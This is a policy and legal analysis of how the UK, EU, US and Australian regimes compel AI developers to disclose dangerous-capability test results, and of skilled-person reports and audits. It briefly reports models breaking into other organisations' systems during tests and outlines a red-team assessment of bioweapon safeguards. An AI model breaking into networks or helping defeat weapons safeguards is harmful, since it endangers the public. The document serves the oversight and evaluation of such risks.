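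The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Providers must list the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, and say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, and a virologist couldn't use it to work out how much dangerous material had passed through the developer's filters.

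### Would the public learn of a failed test?

Suppose a developer finds in March that its new model can break into a company network with very little human help. This capability crosses the danger threshold in the developer's own framework, so the model has failed a dangerous-capability evaluation, as the term is used here. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds classifiers and releases the model in June.

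| Duty | Who sets the questions | Who publishes | Would the public learn of the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency report | Ofcom, from the Schedule 8 list | The provider | No, with the list as it stands |
| DSA reports | The law and the Commission's template | The provider | Very unlikely |
| eSafety notice | eSafety, within the expectations | eSafety, in summary | Only if eSafety asked, and could tie the danger to the service |
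| SB 53 report | The law in outline, the developer in detail | The developer | Probably, in summary |
| EU training-content summary | The AI Office's template | The provider | No |

SB 53 does best because the legislature wrote it for this purpose, but what the public learns under it depends heavily on the developer. The law doesn't prescribe any test or threshold, so a developer that never tests for network attacks has no result to summarise, and one with a higher threshold can truthfully report that its model stayed below it. If a developer wrote that "the model reached our cyber threshold and we applied additional safeguards", the public would learn about the failure in the example, but an expert still wouldn't know how many attempts the model needed or whether the safeguards survived a serious effort to get around them.

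The timing of the report matters more, because the law gives the public the least information about a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release but still uses internally. SB 53 requires the report at release, so if the developer had found the result alarming enough to keep the model in-house, it would not have had to publish anything. It would instead have sent California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see those summaries.

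The EU relies more on confidential reporting. Developers that follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice give the AI Office a full report on each model with systemic risk. They publish a summarised version only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### How much to publish

The best reason to publish is that users, former employees and academics may recognise a false claim that a regulator, with limited staff and knowledge, would accept. X corrected its answer on livestreaming only after publication, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the published report prompted someone to look at the answer again. Public reports can also help a regulator decide when to use its stronger powers. Carnegie UK argued that transparency under the UK regime should give enough information to show where an investigation is needed.

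A public report can help criminals. The Federal Court accepted this in the X case and ordered that X's full answers remain confidential, because they described how the company detects abuse material and an offender could use them to avoid detection. So after three years of litigation over a transparency notice, the public still has only eSafety's account of the answers. This seems a reasonable compromise, and it would carry over quite well to AI. A statement that a model can carry out a network attack is much less useful to a criminal than a transcript of the model doing it, though thieves could still learn from it which weights are worth stealing.

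Companies make a similar argument about trade secrets. It is stronger for a list of data sources or a description of a training method, which may be worth a lot to a competitor, than for the fact that a model crossed a safety threshold, which would mostly embarrass the company. SB 53's requirement to describe each redaction helps, although outsiders cannot check whether the description is fair.

Reports that companies write to look good are harder to deal with. A platform can report removing ten million posts without saying how many it missed, and an AI developer can report only the tests that went well. Regulators can counter this by asking several companies the same specific questions and penalising blank or misleading answers, as eSafety has tried to do. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets the company choose which tests to run.

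Even an honestly reported test result may mislead readers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A reader who sees "passed" may conclude that the model is safe. Published results therefore need to include the test conditions, but this makes the report longer, and fewer people will read it.

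Outside evaluators could make company reports more credible if companies did not control what the evaluators publish. In September 2026 six large technology companies pledged at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but NPR found that evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in principle. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an October 2026 opinion piece in the Financial Express, argues that companies and evaluators should agree on publication rules before they have a finding to dispute. Under its proposal, evaluators would control their technical conclusions, and companies could correct errors and point out security risks. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold, and the public version would record the reasons for any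 redaction and any important disagreement. This is better than letting either side decide alone, but a company might not honor a voluntary contract after a very damaging finding. A regulator with the power to order publication could enforce the arrangement.

### Compelled speech in the United States

In the United States, a law that requires a company to publish something can violate the First Amendment, which also protects the right not to speak. Courts are fairly lenient when a law requires a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, such as a product warning. They are much stricter when a law requires it to express a view on a disputed subject.

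California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how their rules defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced those rules. The state would publish the reports. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company reveal its opinions on controversial political questions. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

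Australia has no equivalent limit. In June 2023 eSafety sent Twitter a second notice, this time about online hate. eSafety's *Summary of response to non-periodic notice issued to X Corp. (Twitter)* (2024) shows that the regulator asked about the company's hateful conduct policy, which is very close to what California could not require of the same company.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, brought a similar challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. It sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. A federal district judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case proceeded. This was a preliminary ruling, so it didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. A description of datasets looks more like a factual product disclosure than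 a definition of hate speech does, which should help California.

SB 53 mixes fact and opinion. A model's score on a hacking test is a fact about a product, while a company's judgement of whether the model poses a catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion, and on a subject that people dispute fiercely. A company challenging the law would probably target the parts that deal with such judgements.

Confidential reporting avoids some of these problems. The company isn't forced to address the public, and a trade secret normally remains a secret if the agency that receives it must protect it. American regulators have long collected unpublished records from banks and drug companies. But confidentiality isn't a complete defence. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court considered a California law that required businesses to assess how their services might harm children and to give the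 assessments to the attorney general on request. Although the state would have kept the assessments confidential, the court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made businesses form and express opinions about harm. On that reasoning, a regulator's demand for existing test logs and transcripts would be easier to defend in court than an order that a developer assess how dangerous its model is.

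## Compelled information requests

Applying each law to the same confidential demand shows how far regulators' powers to compel information go for AI. In this example, a developer has tested whether its new model can break into a company's network, and a regulator wants the scores, the method and settings, and transcripts of every run, including any that the developer left out of its own summary. These files are already on the developer's servers, so the regulator only needs a law that makes the developer send them.

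### Section 100 of the UK Act, clause by clause

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand "any information" it needs for its online safety functions. Those functions limit the power, because although the purposes listed in subsection (6) are only examples, any other purpose must still belong to an online safety function.

The demand for the network test fails at this clause because the functions Parliament gave Ofcom concern what happens to people on online services, not whether an unreleased model can get into a corporate network. A demand could satisfy it if the developer had built the model into a social network and tested whether it would write scam messages for users, since the results would bear on the provider's duty to assess the risk of fraud. Ofcom might try to present the network test as research, but it would have to explain how a break-in by a model that the public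 can't use relates to online safety.

Most of the other clauses would help Ofcom. It can make a company "obtain or generate" information, so a company can't fully answer a request by saying it doesn't have a document. According to Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), if a company says informally that some information is unavailable, the regulator may send a notice requiring it to confirm this formally. A provider that claimed to have kept no transcripts would then have to repeat the claim in a formal reply, and Ofcom could have it prosecuted if it was lying.

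Subsection (4) requires a demand to be proportionate. To judge this, Ofcom says it considers the cost and feasibility for the company, the company's size, how robust the evidence needs to be, whether it could get the information elsewhere, and the resources it would need to process the reply. A wealthy developer would struggle to object to the cost of copying existing files, but could more plausibly argue that Ofcom has no staff able to interpret ten thousand transcripts of hacking attempts.

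A company can't refuse an Ofcom information request on the grounds that the answer contains trade secrets. It must provide them and mark the specific words or figures it considers confidential. Ofcom says it will rarely accept a blanket claim over a whole document. Section 393 of the Communications Act protects information about businesses from disclosure, and breaching it is a crime. Ofcom may share what it learns with foreign regulators that ministers have listed, but only for functions that correspond to its own or for related criminal cases. It probably couldn't share a report on network attacks with a foreign AI regulator.

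Subsection (9) excludes legally privileged material. According to Ofcom, privilege protects documents whose dominant purpose is to get or give legal advice, and documents that a company or its lawyers create mainly for current or prospective litigation. Sending a file to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged, and a company that withholds something should summarise it and explain why it claims privilege. Logs from a routine cyber evaluation are very unlikely to qualify. A review that the developer's lawyers commissioned after a real break-in because they expected a lawsuit might well qualify, and it could be the most candid account of the break-in.

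Subsection (5) gives a closed list of recipients, but its last entry covers anyone who appears to have the information or to be able to get it. That is wide enough to include an AI laboratory with no regulated service, or an outside firm that ran the test for it. The demand fails because of Ofcom's purpose, whoever receives the notice.

Section 102 requires Ofcom to state its purpose in the notice, and that purpose also limits how it uses the answer. To use the answer for a different purpose, Ofcom will generally send a new notice or ask for consent. So if an inquiry into children's safety turned up results from a hacking test, Ofcom couldn't simply use them to oversee AI. The guidance is more helpful on vague answers, because Ofcom treats the reply to a clarification question as part of the reply to the original notice and can take enforcement action if the company doesn't answer.

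If a company fails to comply with a notice, the senior manager it had to name under section 103 also commits an offence, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. Ofcom can require only organisations, not individual providers, to name a manager. The manager's liability is probably the most forceful part of the UK regime, since a large company may absorb a fine but few managers will risk prosecution to protect a test report. This liability does not help Ofcom enforce a demand it had no power to make.

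Ofcom updated the guidance in December 2025 and announced changes concerning investigations into the deaths of children. When a coroner gives it certain details, Ofcom must now order the relevant services to preserve data. It has no similar duty for the logs of AI tests, which a developer might delete as a matter of routine before anyone asks for them.

### Simple requests and decisions in the EU

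Article 67 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces, lets the European Commission demand information from a very large platform or search engine by simple request or by formal decision. In either case, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline. In a decision, it must also tell the company about daily penalties and the right to go to the Court of Justice.

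Under Article 74, also in Prighter's copy, the Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to either a simple request or a request by decision, but it can fine a failure to reply only if the request was made by decision. A company with something to hide is therefore safer ignoring a simple request than answering it incompletely. Ignoring the request also gains the company time, though not necessarily much. Agence Europe's *European Commission requests additional information from Bing in DSA context* reported that the search engine had not responded to a March 2024 request about the risks of its generative AI features. On 17 May the Commission sent a legally binding request with a deadline of 27 May.

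After a decision, the Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until it receives a correct and complete answer (Article 76, reproduced by Prighter). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is about €14 million a day, which would equal the maximum 1 percent fine after 73 days. National authorities, which supervise the smaller services, can also fine a failure to reply, up to the same 1 percent limit (Council of the EU, 2022, final text).

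The Bing case shows that Article 67 can apply to generative AI inside a designated service. If Microsoft had tested how Bing's chatbot responded to requests for malware, the Commission could plausibly have demanded the results to check Bing's assessment of systemic risks. The demand for the network test fails if the developer runs no designated platform or search engine. The Commission can also question other businesses, including auditors, but only those that may know something about "the suspected infringement". If the developer does run a designated service, the demand will probably still fail, because an unreleased model that isn't part of the service has little to do with the service's compliance.

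It is less clear whether the Commission must suspect an infringement before it requests information from a platform. Article 67 grants the power for all the Commission's supervisory tasks, which include monitoring, but the phrase "such information" seems to refer back to information about a suspected infringement. On a looser reading, the reference to a suspected infringement only limits which third parties the Commission can ask.

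Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, order companies to answer specific questions in writing. The FTC doesn't need to suspect wrongdoing, and it can use the power for a general study that has no enforcement purpose. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how they tested and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The power covers a company's business practices in general, so the FTC could probably also use it to ask OpenAI about a cyber evaluation, even for an unreleased model. But to act on a dangerous result, the FTC would need another legal basis, such as evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice.

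### What Article 91 covers and what silence costs

The AI Act's power is narrower than Ofcom's in most respects, but it covers the models that frontier AI oversight is concerned with. Article 91 allows the European Commission to request from the provider of a general-purpose AI model the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must describe the provider's evaluation strategies in detail and include the results. Article 55 also requires the provider of such a model to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave.

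The demand for the network test therefore succeeds, at least for a model on the EU market. The documentation clause covers the results and main methods, and the Commission would rely on "additional information" for the transcripts and omitted runs. The developer might object that reading thousands of transcripts is unnecessary when a good summary exists. The Commission could reply that it can't tell from the developer's own summary whether the test was state of the art. That is a strong argument, because a result depends so much on the number of attempts and the tools. The Commission's position is weaker for models released before August 2025, because their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

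Article 91 doesn't contain the words "obtain or generate". The Commission can probably use it to make a provider write a new explanation, but probably couldn't use it to make the provider run a new test. This limit matters less for the Commission than it would for Ofcom. If a provider with a systemic-risk model replied that it had never tested for network attacks, it would come close to admitting a breach of Article 55. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under a separate power.

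Article 91 also has only one kind of request. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine in either case is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

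Article 91 can confuse readers on this point because it requires the Commission to warn the provider about fines for false or incomplete answers, but doesn't mention a warning about not answering. A provider could complain that it wasn't warned, but this would be a weak defence against the plain words of Article 101. Christoph gives a lower maximum fine of 1 percent or €7.5 million for ignoring a request, which doesn't match the official text. The figure may come from Article 99, which sets that maximum for giving national authorities false information about AI systems.

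| Request | No answer | False or incomplete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom information notice | Offence by the provider; fine up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Same fine; also an offence if knowingly or recklessly false |
| DSA simple request | No fine | Up to 1% of turnover |
| DSA decision | Up to 1%, plus daily penalties | Up to 1%, plus daily penalties |
| AI Act request | Up to 3% or €15 million | Up to 3% or €15 million |

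The AI Act has the higher maximum fine of the two EU laws, but the DSA may be better at getting an answer quickly. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments when it lists the factors for setting an amount, but it doesn't empower the Commission to impose them. A developer that wanted to delay its answer until after a product launch would face a single fine at the end of a long procedure.

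*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out that procedure. The European Commission can send requests before it opens proceedings. Before it can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, let it see the documents they relied on, and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The Court of Justice can afterwards cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of a misleading answer.

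### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first information requests under Article 91 within a month of getting its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Sources disagree about the day. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. A legal briefing on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, gives 29 August. That is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*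 (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

There were two sets of questions. The safety set covered the security of the models, independent outside evaluations, and how providers monitor a model once it is on the market. The copyright set also covered the public summaries of training data. According to Mondaq, the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies, which had neither published a detailed summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. But Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, so the figure of more than 30 looks like the approximate total for both sets.

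The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The requests came after models from both American companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. A company that received no request hasn't necessarily satisfied the Commission. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) cites Virkkunen as saying that the Commission left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

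It is also unclear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", and under the DSA a company can ignore a simple request without being fined. According to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, the Commission's spokesman also called them simple requests when he declined to name the companies, though he may only have meant that no company was accused of wrongdoing. The briefing on Mondaq explains that the AI Act does allow simple requests that companies needn't answer, but these concern AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot from the company that made the underlying model. The power to request information about the models themselves comes from Article 91.

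The text of the law therefore required the companies to answer. Virkkunen had also said earlier in 2026 that requests for information would become mandatory in August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Some doubt remains because the letters aren't public and no court has ruled on the point. A company that took a "simple" request to be optional might at least persuade a court to reduce its fine.

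Little is known about the replies. On 11 October Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, which suggests that most or all had replied. By early December the Commission had announced no finding or fine based on them, as far as is publicly known. It had not published the questions either, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked for complete cyber evaluations or only for a description of how the companies arrange them. Older requests under the DSA are similarly secret. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which examines the Commission's case against X, found enforcement "substantially opaque" because so few legal documents are public.

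### Knowing what to ask for

All of these powers require the regulator to specify the information it wants. This protects companies from limitless demands, but an answer can be true and complete and still leave out the most important fact. If the Commission asks for every cyber evaluation of a named model, the developer needn't mention a stronger model that its staff use internally under another name. If the Commission asks for "the results", it may get the final scores without the earlier run in which the model had better tools and did twice as well. Fines for incomplete answers don't prevent these omissions, because a company only has to provide what the regulator asked for.

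Online safety regulators have less trouble knowing what to ask for, because they can open the app themselves. An Ofcom official who sees livestreams on a platform can ask how the company detects abuse in them. A regulator can't inspect an unreleased model from outside, so it has to guess what the developer tested and found. It could partly solve this problem by first requesting an index of every model that staff can use and every dangerous-capability test since a given date, including abandoned tests. For each test, the index would give the model version, the person responsible and where the company stores the logs. The regulator could then request the full records for a sample. This would take at least two rounds of letters, and a developer could still leave something off the index, but only by making a specific false statement.

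People outside the AI Office can also suggest what to ask. Mätzler notes that the Office has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on top of someone else's model. An employee who knows the internal name of a test could help the Office more than broad questions would. Under Article 91, the Commission may also request information that the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, needs for its work. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab 48.

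Ofcom's power is better designed for this problem than the AI Act's in one respect, because Ofcom can send a notice to anyone who appears to have the information. Within its own field, it could ask a provider and the provider's contractor for the same test results and compare the answers. Article 91 of the AI Act applies only to the model's provider and its representative, so the AI Office can't use it to question an outside evaluator that ran a cyber test or a cloud company whose records might reveal a training run. The Office would need another power, or their voluntary help, to find out whether the developer had left something out.

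Regulators also need staff who know how AI developers work to write better questions, and staff to read the answers. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Pour Demain, a policy organisation whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The AI Office seems aware of the difficulty. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing, and Virkkunen told TVN24 that the office had sent guidance with the safety requests on how companies should arrange outside evaluations. If the companies follow it, their next answers should be easier to compare, and the AI Office will have a better idea of what is missing.

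## Skilled-person reports and independent audits

A regulator that can't interpret ten thousand transcripts of hacking attempts may be able to make the company pay for someone who can. In a skilled person's report, an outside expert answers questions that the regulator sets. An independent audit is also done by an outsider, but it follows a fixed scope and standard and usually happens every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. British online safety law relies on skilled person's reports, and the EU's Digital Services Act relies on yearly audits.

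### An expert at the company's expense

Under section 104 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can order a skilled person's report when it considers one necessary for either of two purposes. The first is to help it identify and assess a failure, or possible failure, to comply with the Act. The second is to help it understand how likely a provider is to fail to comply and how to reduce that risk, but this applies only if Ofcom considers that the provider may be at risk of failing. Ofcom therefore doesn't need proof of a breach, but it can't order a report purely for research, although it can issue an information notice for that purpose.

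The failure must also concern a duty on a closed list, which includes risk assessments, illegal content, children's safety, complaints, record-keeping and transparency reports. As enacted, the list doesn't include the duty to answer information notices. In the inquiry into children's feeds, Ofcom was considering an expert's report to verify what the platforms had said. Under that list, Ofcom could ask an expert whether TikTok's feed meets the children's safety duties and compare the finding with TikTok's reply, but it probably couldn't commission a report on the reply alone.

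Ofcom can appoint the expert itself or order the provider to do so. If the provider makes the appointment, Ofcom either nominates the expert or approves the provider's choice. Ofcom says it will approve only candidates with the necessary skills and no conflict of interest, although the provider may consider cost when choosing. In either case, Ofcom sets the questions and typically asks to see a draft of the report. The provider pays the expert directly, and a court can enforce the debt.

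Ofcom can order an expert's report only on the provider of a regulated service, but a wider group must give the expert any assistance the expert reasonably requires. This duty covers the provider's current and former staff, its contractors on the matters in question and "other providers of internet services". Former staff could be especially useful, because they may know about tests that the company dropped.

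Suppose a social network runs a chatbot on a model it rents from an AI laboratory. If Ofcom ordered a report on the social network, the laboratory would probably have to help the expert writing it, either as a contractor or as a provider of an internet service. The expert could reasonably ask how the model's filters work and how often they fail. But the laboratory would only have to help with a report about the social network, so the expert couldn't use that duty to investigate the laboratory's unreleased models.

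Ofcom must obtain a report before it issues a technology notice under section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Such a notice can require a service to use accredited technology to find terrorism or child sexual abuse content, or to try to develop or obtain technology that finds child sexual abuse content. Under section 122, Ofcom must itself appoint the expert, who reports on whether to issue the notice and what to require. A technology notice can extend to private messages, so it makes sense that Parliament wanted independent technical advice beforehand. The provider sees the final report only when Ofcom warns it that a notice may follow, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety* (2026).

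By late 2026 Ofcom had not announced any skilled person's reports for online safety. Its account of its approach to supervision lists the report among its tools but gives no example of its use, and describes handling a comparable problem without one. After reviewing Snap's assessment of illegal content alongside other evidence, Ofcom found that the assessment did not accurately represent the risks and gave the company a last chance to address Ofcom's concerns. The compulsory reports had not begun either, since Ofcom (2026) told Parliament that the rules on technology notices were not yet active in 2025.

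Ofcom may have commissioned a report without saying so, because the law restricts what it can disclose about businesses. But it prefers to ask questions itself. By 26 February 2026 it had sent 197 information notices to businesses with addresses in the United States, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026).

### What routine use looks like in finance

Section 104 closely resembles section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses to order the same kind of report on banks, insurers and other financial firms. The FCA's condition for ordering a report is looser than Ofcom's. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* explains that the regulator can commission a review if it is concerned about a firm's activities or wants further analysis.

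The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* records 31 commissions that year. Twelve were about financial crime, eight about controls and risk management, and four about governance and culture. Only one was about technology. Eleven outside firms did all the work. The firm under review appointed the expert in 26 cases and the FCA in five. In the following quarter the FCA commissioned eight more reviews and appointed none of the experts itself, even though it has a panel for direct appointments. So even where a regulator uses this power routinely, the company under review normally chooses the expert and the regulator approves the choice.

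The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. Three of them were insurance reviews that cost £624,784 in total, or about £208,000 each, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. Even that would be a small amount for a leading AI developer, which suggests that a regulator with a power like section 166 could make such a company pay for a thorough review without straining its finances much.

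The time these reviews take is a bigger obstacle. The FCA's *Information on the number of reports on authorised firms by skilled persons* (2025) covers 20 reviews of pension and investment firms that the regulator commissioned in the year to March 2024. Some were still in progress on 1 April 2025, at least a year after the FCA ordered them. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of roughly one major AI model release every 110 days. At that rate, three newer models could appear during a year-long review.

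The delay matters less for reviews of how a company is run, because their findings stay valid for longer than the results of model tests. Most of the FCA's reviews are of this kind. An expert could use the same approach to check whether a developer controls access to its model weights or follows its own release rules.

### The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under one chapter of the law, which include handling reports of illegal content, assessing systemic risks and keeping a public archive of advertisements. The auditor also checks whether the company has kept any commitments it made under the DSA's codes of conduct. The company hires the auditor without needing the Commission's approval.

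Several restrictions are meant to keep the auditor independent. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions.

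Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436 sets the audit method. Auditors must reach "reasonable" assurance, which means high confidence but not certainty. They choose their tests according to the risk of missing a breach. They can work as a consortium if no single firm has all the skills needed. For each duty, they give a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

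The first reports came out in late 2024, and most of the overall opinions were negative. A platform could get a negative overall opinion for gaps in its advertising archive or for ignoring the risk of suicide among teenage users, so readers have to look at the conclusions on individual duties to see how serious the failures were. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, including some of the most important ones.

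More fundamentally, auditors lack a firm standard for judging the most important duties. The DSA requires measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but doesn't specify, for instance, how much self-harm content a child's feed can contain before the measures count as ineffective. The auditor starts with the benchmarks the company uses to judge its own compliance. It can reject a weak benchmark, but has no official figure to use instead. A company that pays its auditor and proposes the standard has a lot of influence over the result, even if everyone follows the independence rules.

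Publishing the audit report is a partial safeguard, because outsiders can examine the benchmarks in the public version and object to them. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the recommendations or why it won't. Ofcom has no comparable duty to publish a skilled person's report.

### Choosing an auditor for an AI developer

Frontier developers currently give outsiders access mostly through individually negotiated contracts. Brundage and colleagues note that this gives developers considerable influence over an assessment's timing and scope and what the evaluators publish. A power like section 104 would let a regulator set the timing and the questions. An audit duty like Article 37 would fix the scope and require publication, but the developer would still choose the auditor.

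Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. They also propose standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They would add an oversight body, similar to the one that supervises auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would address a problem that the DSA's rules leave open, because it would check auditors' work across many companies.

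Strict independence rules could also shrink the already small pool of experts, since many people who know how to test a frontier model have probably worked at a company that builds one. A long waiting period would exclude some of the best-qualified auditors. Letting developers choose from an accredited list might be enough for routine audits. When a regulator suspects that a developer has misled it, it would be safer for the regulator to appoint the expert itself, as Ofcom must do before issuing a technology notice.

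Outside auditors also create a security risk. Gomez and colleagues observe that a fully outsourced audit has fewer problems with independence than an in-house one, but exposes more sensitive information. Besides secure rooms, they suggest time limits and different levels of access for different auditors. These measures are familiar to companies that already let financial auditors and security testers see their secrets, though model weights are probably more valuable to a thief than most of what those people see.

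Yearly audits alone are a poor fit for AI companies. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings should lapse when those conditions change. They recommend periodic reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for things that change daily. Ofcom's power fits the extra reviews fairly well, since Ofcom can order a report whenever the legal conditions are met. The DSA requires at least one audit a year but doesn't require another when a platform changes its systems.

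### Audit rules written for AI

Some American legislators have drafted audit rules specifically for AI. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits of large developers from 2028. How much these audits could establish depends on the auditor's access. An auditor entitled only to documents could check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, but would struggle to find out whether the model would help someone build a weapon.

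California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. The register would help a regulator find auditors and identify bad ones. But enrolment wouldn't give an auditor the right to enter a company or query a model, which would require another law or the developer's consent.

SB 813, another Californian bill from 2025, took a more indirect approach. As introduced, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm the models caused. Certification was voluntary, so a developer could have refused access to its model by forgoing this protection. But a certifying body could have refused to certify any developer that withheld what it needed, which might have secured deep access from companies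 worried about being sued. However, competing bodies might have attracted customers by asking for less.

If an auditor's access has to come from a contract, all three make it less certain than it is under the DSA, which provides for access to "all relevant data and premises". Even the DSA's wording leaves unclear whether a developer must prepare a special version of its model, raise its query limits or allow fine-tuning.

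### One assignment: do the weapons safeguards work?

Suppose a regulator tells an expert to judge whether a developer's safeguards stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to refuse requests for such help, runs safety classifiers, and suspends the accounts of users who keep asking.

The expert would first need a helpful-only version of the model. If this version gives no useful help with a weapon, the safeguards hardly matter yet. If it does help, the expert needs to attack the complete product, then repeat the attacks with each safeguard turned off in turn to see how much protection it adds. The expert could use logs of real requests to see what the classifiers have blocked and, with enough checking, what they have missed. Someone who stole the weights could avoid all of these safeguards, so the expert would also need to examine the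 company's security and find out which employees can turn the safeguards off.

Testing the complete product takes a lot of attempts. Say the expert tries 1,000 attacks and none succeeds. If p is the true chance that an attack of this kind succeeds, the chance of seeing no success at all is:

(1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.003. The expert can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would succeed. To lower this limit to 1 in 10,000, the expert would need about 30,000 failed attacks. The developer would have to exempt the expert's accounts from suspension and supply the computing power. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested, and somebody might invent a better one soon afterwards.

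Someone also has to grade the model's answers, and it takes a virologist rather than a software engineer to tell whether instructions for growing a virus would work. The regulator would probably need a team with both kinds of expertise, and Brundage and colleagues suggest using consortia and subcontractors to assemble one. Some members would need security clearance if the team had to compare the answers with what governments know about real weapons programmes. Because the transcripts would be dangerous, the team might have to work on the developer's premises and leave the transcripts there.

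The team might also need legal protection. British terrorism law includes offences concerning information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and a tester who succeeds may end up with such information. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protections for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice.

A benchmark for judging whether the safeguards are adequate is the hardest thing to supply. An attack success rate of 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable if each attempt takes a day of skilled work, but not if a computer can run a million attempts overnight. The expert could measure the rate, but somebody else would have to decide how much risk is tolerable. Without an official standard, the expert could only compare the result with the developer's promises, or choose a threshold and defend it.

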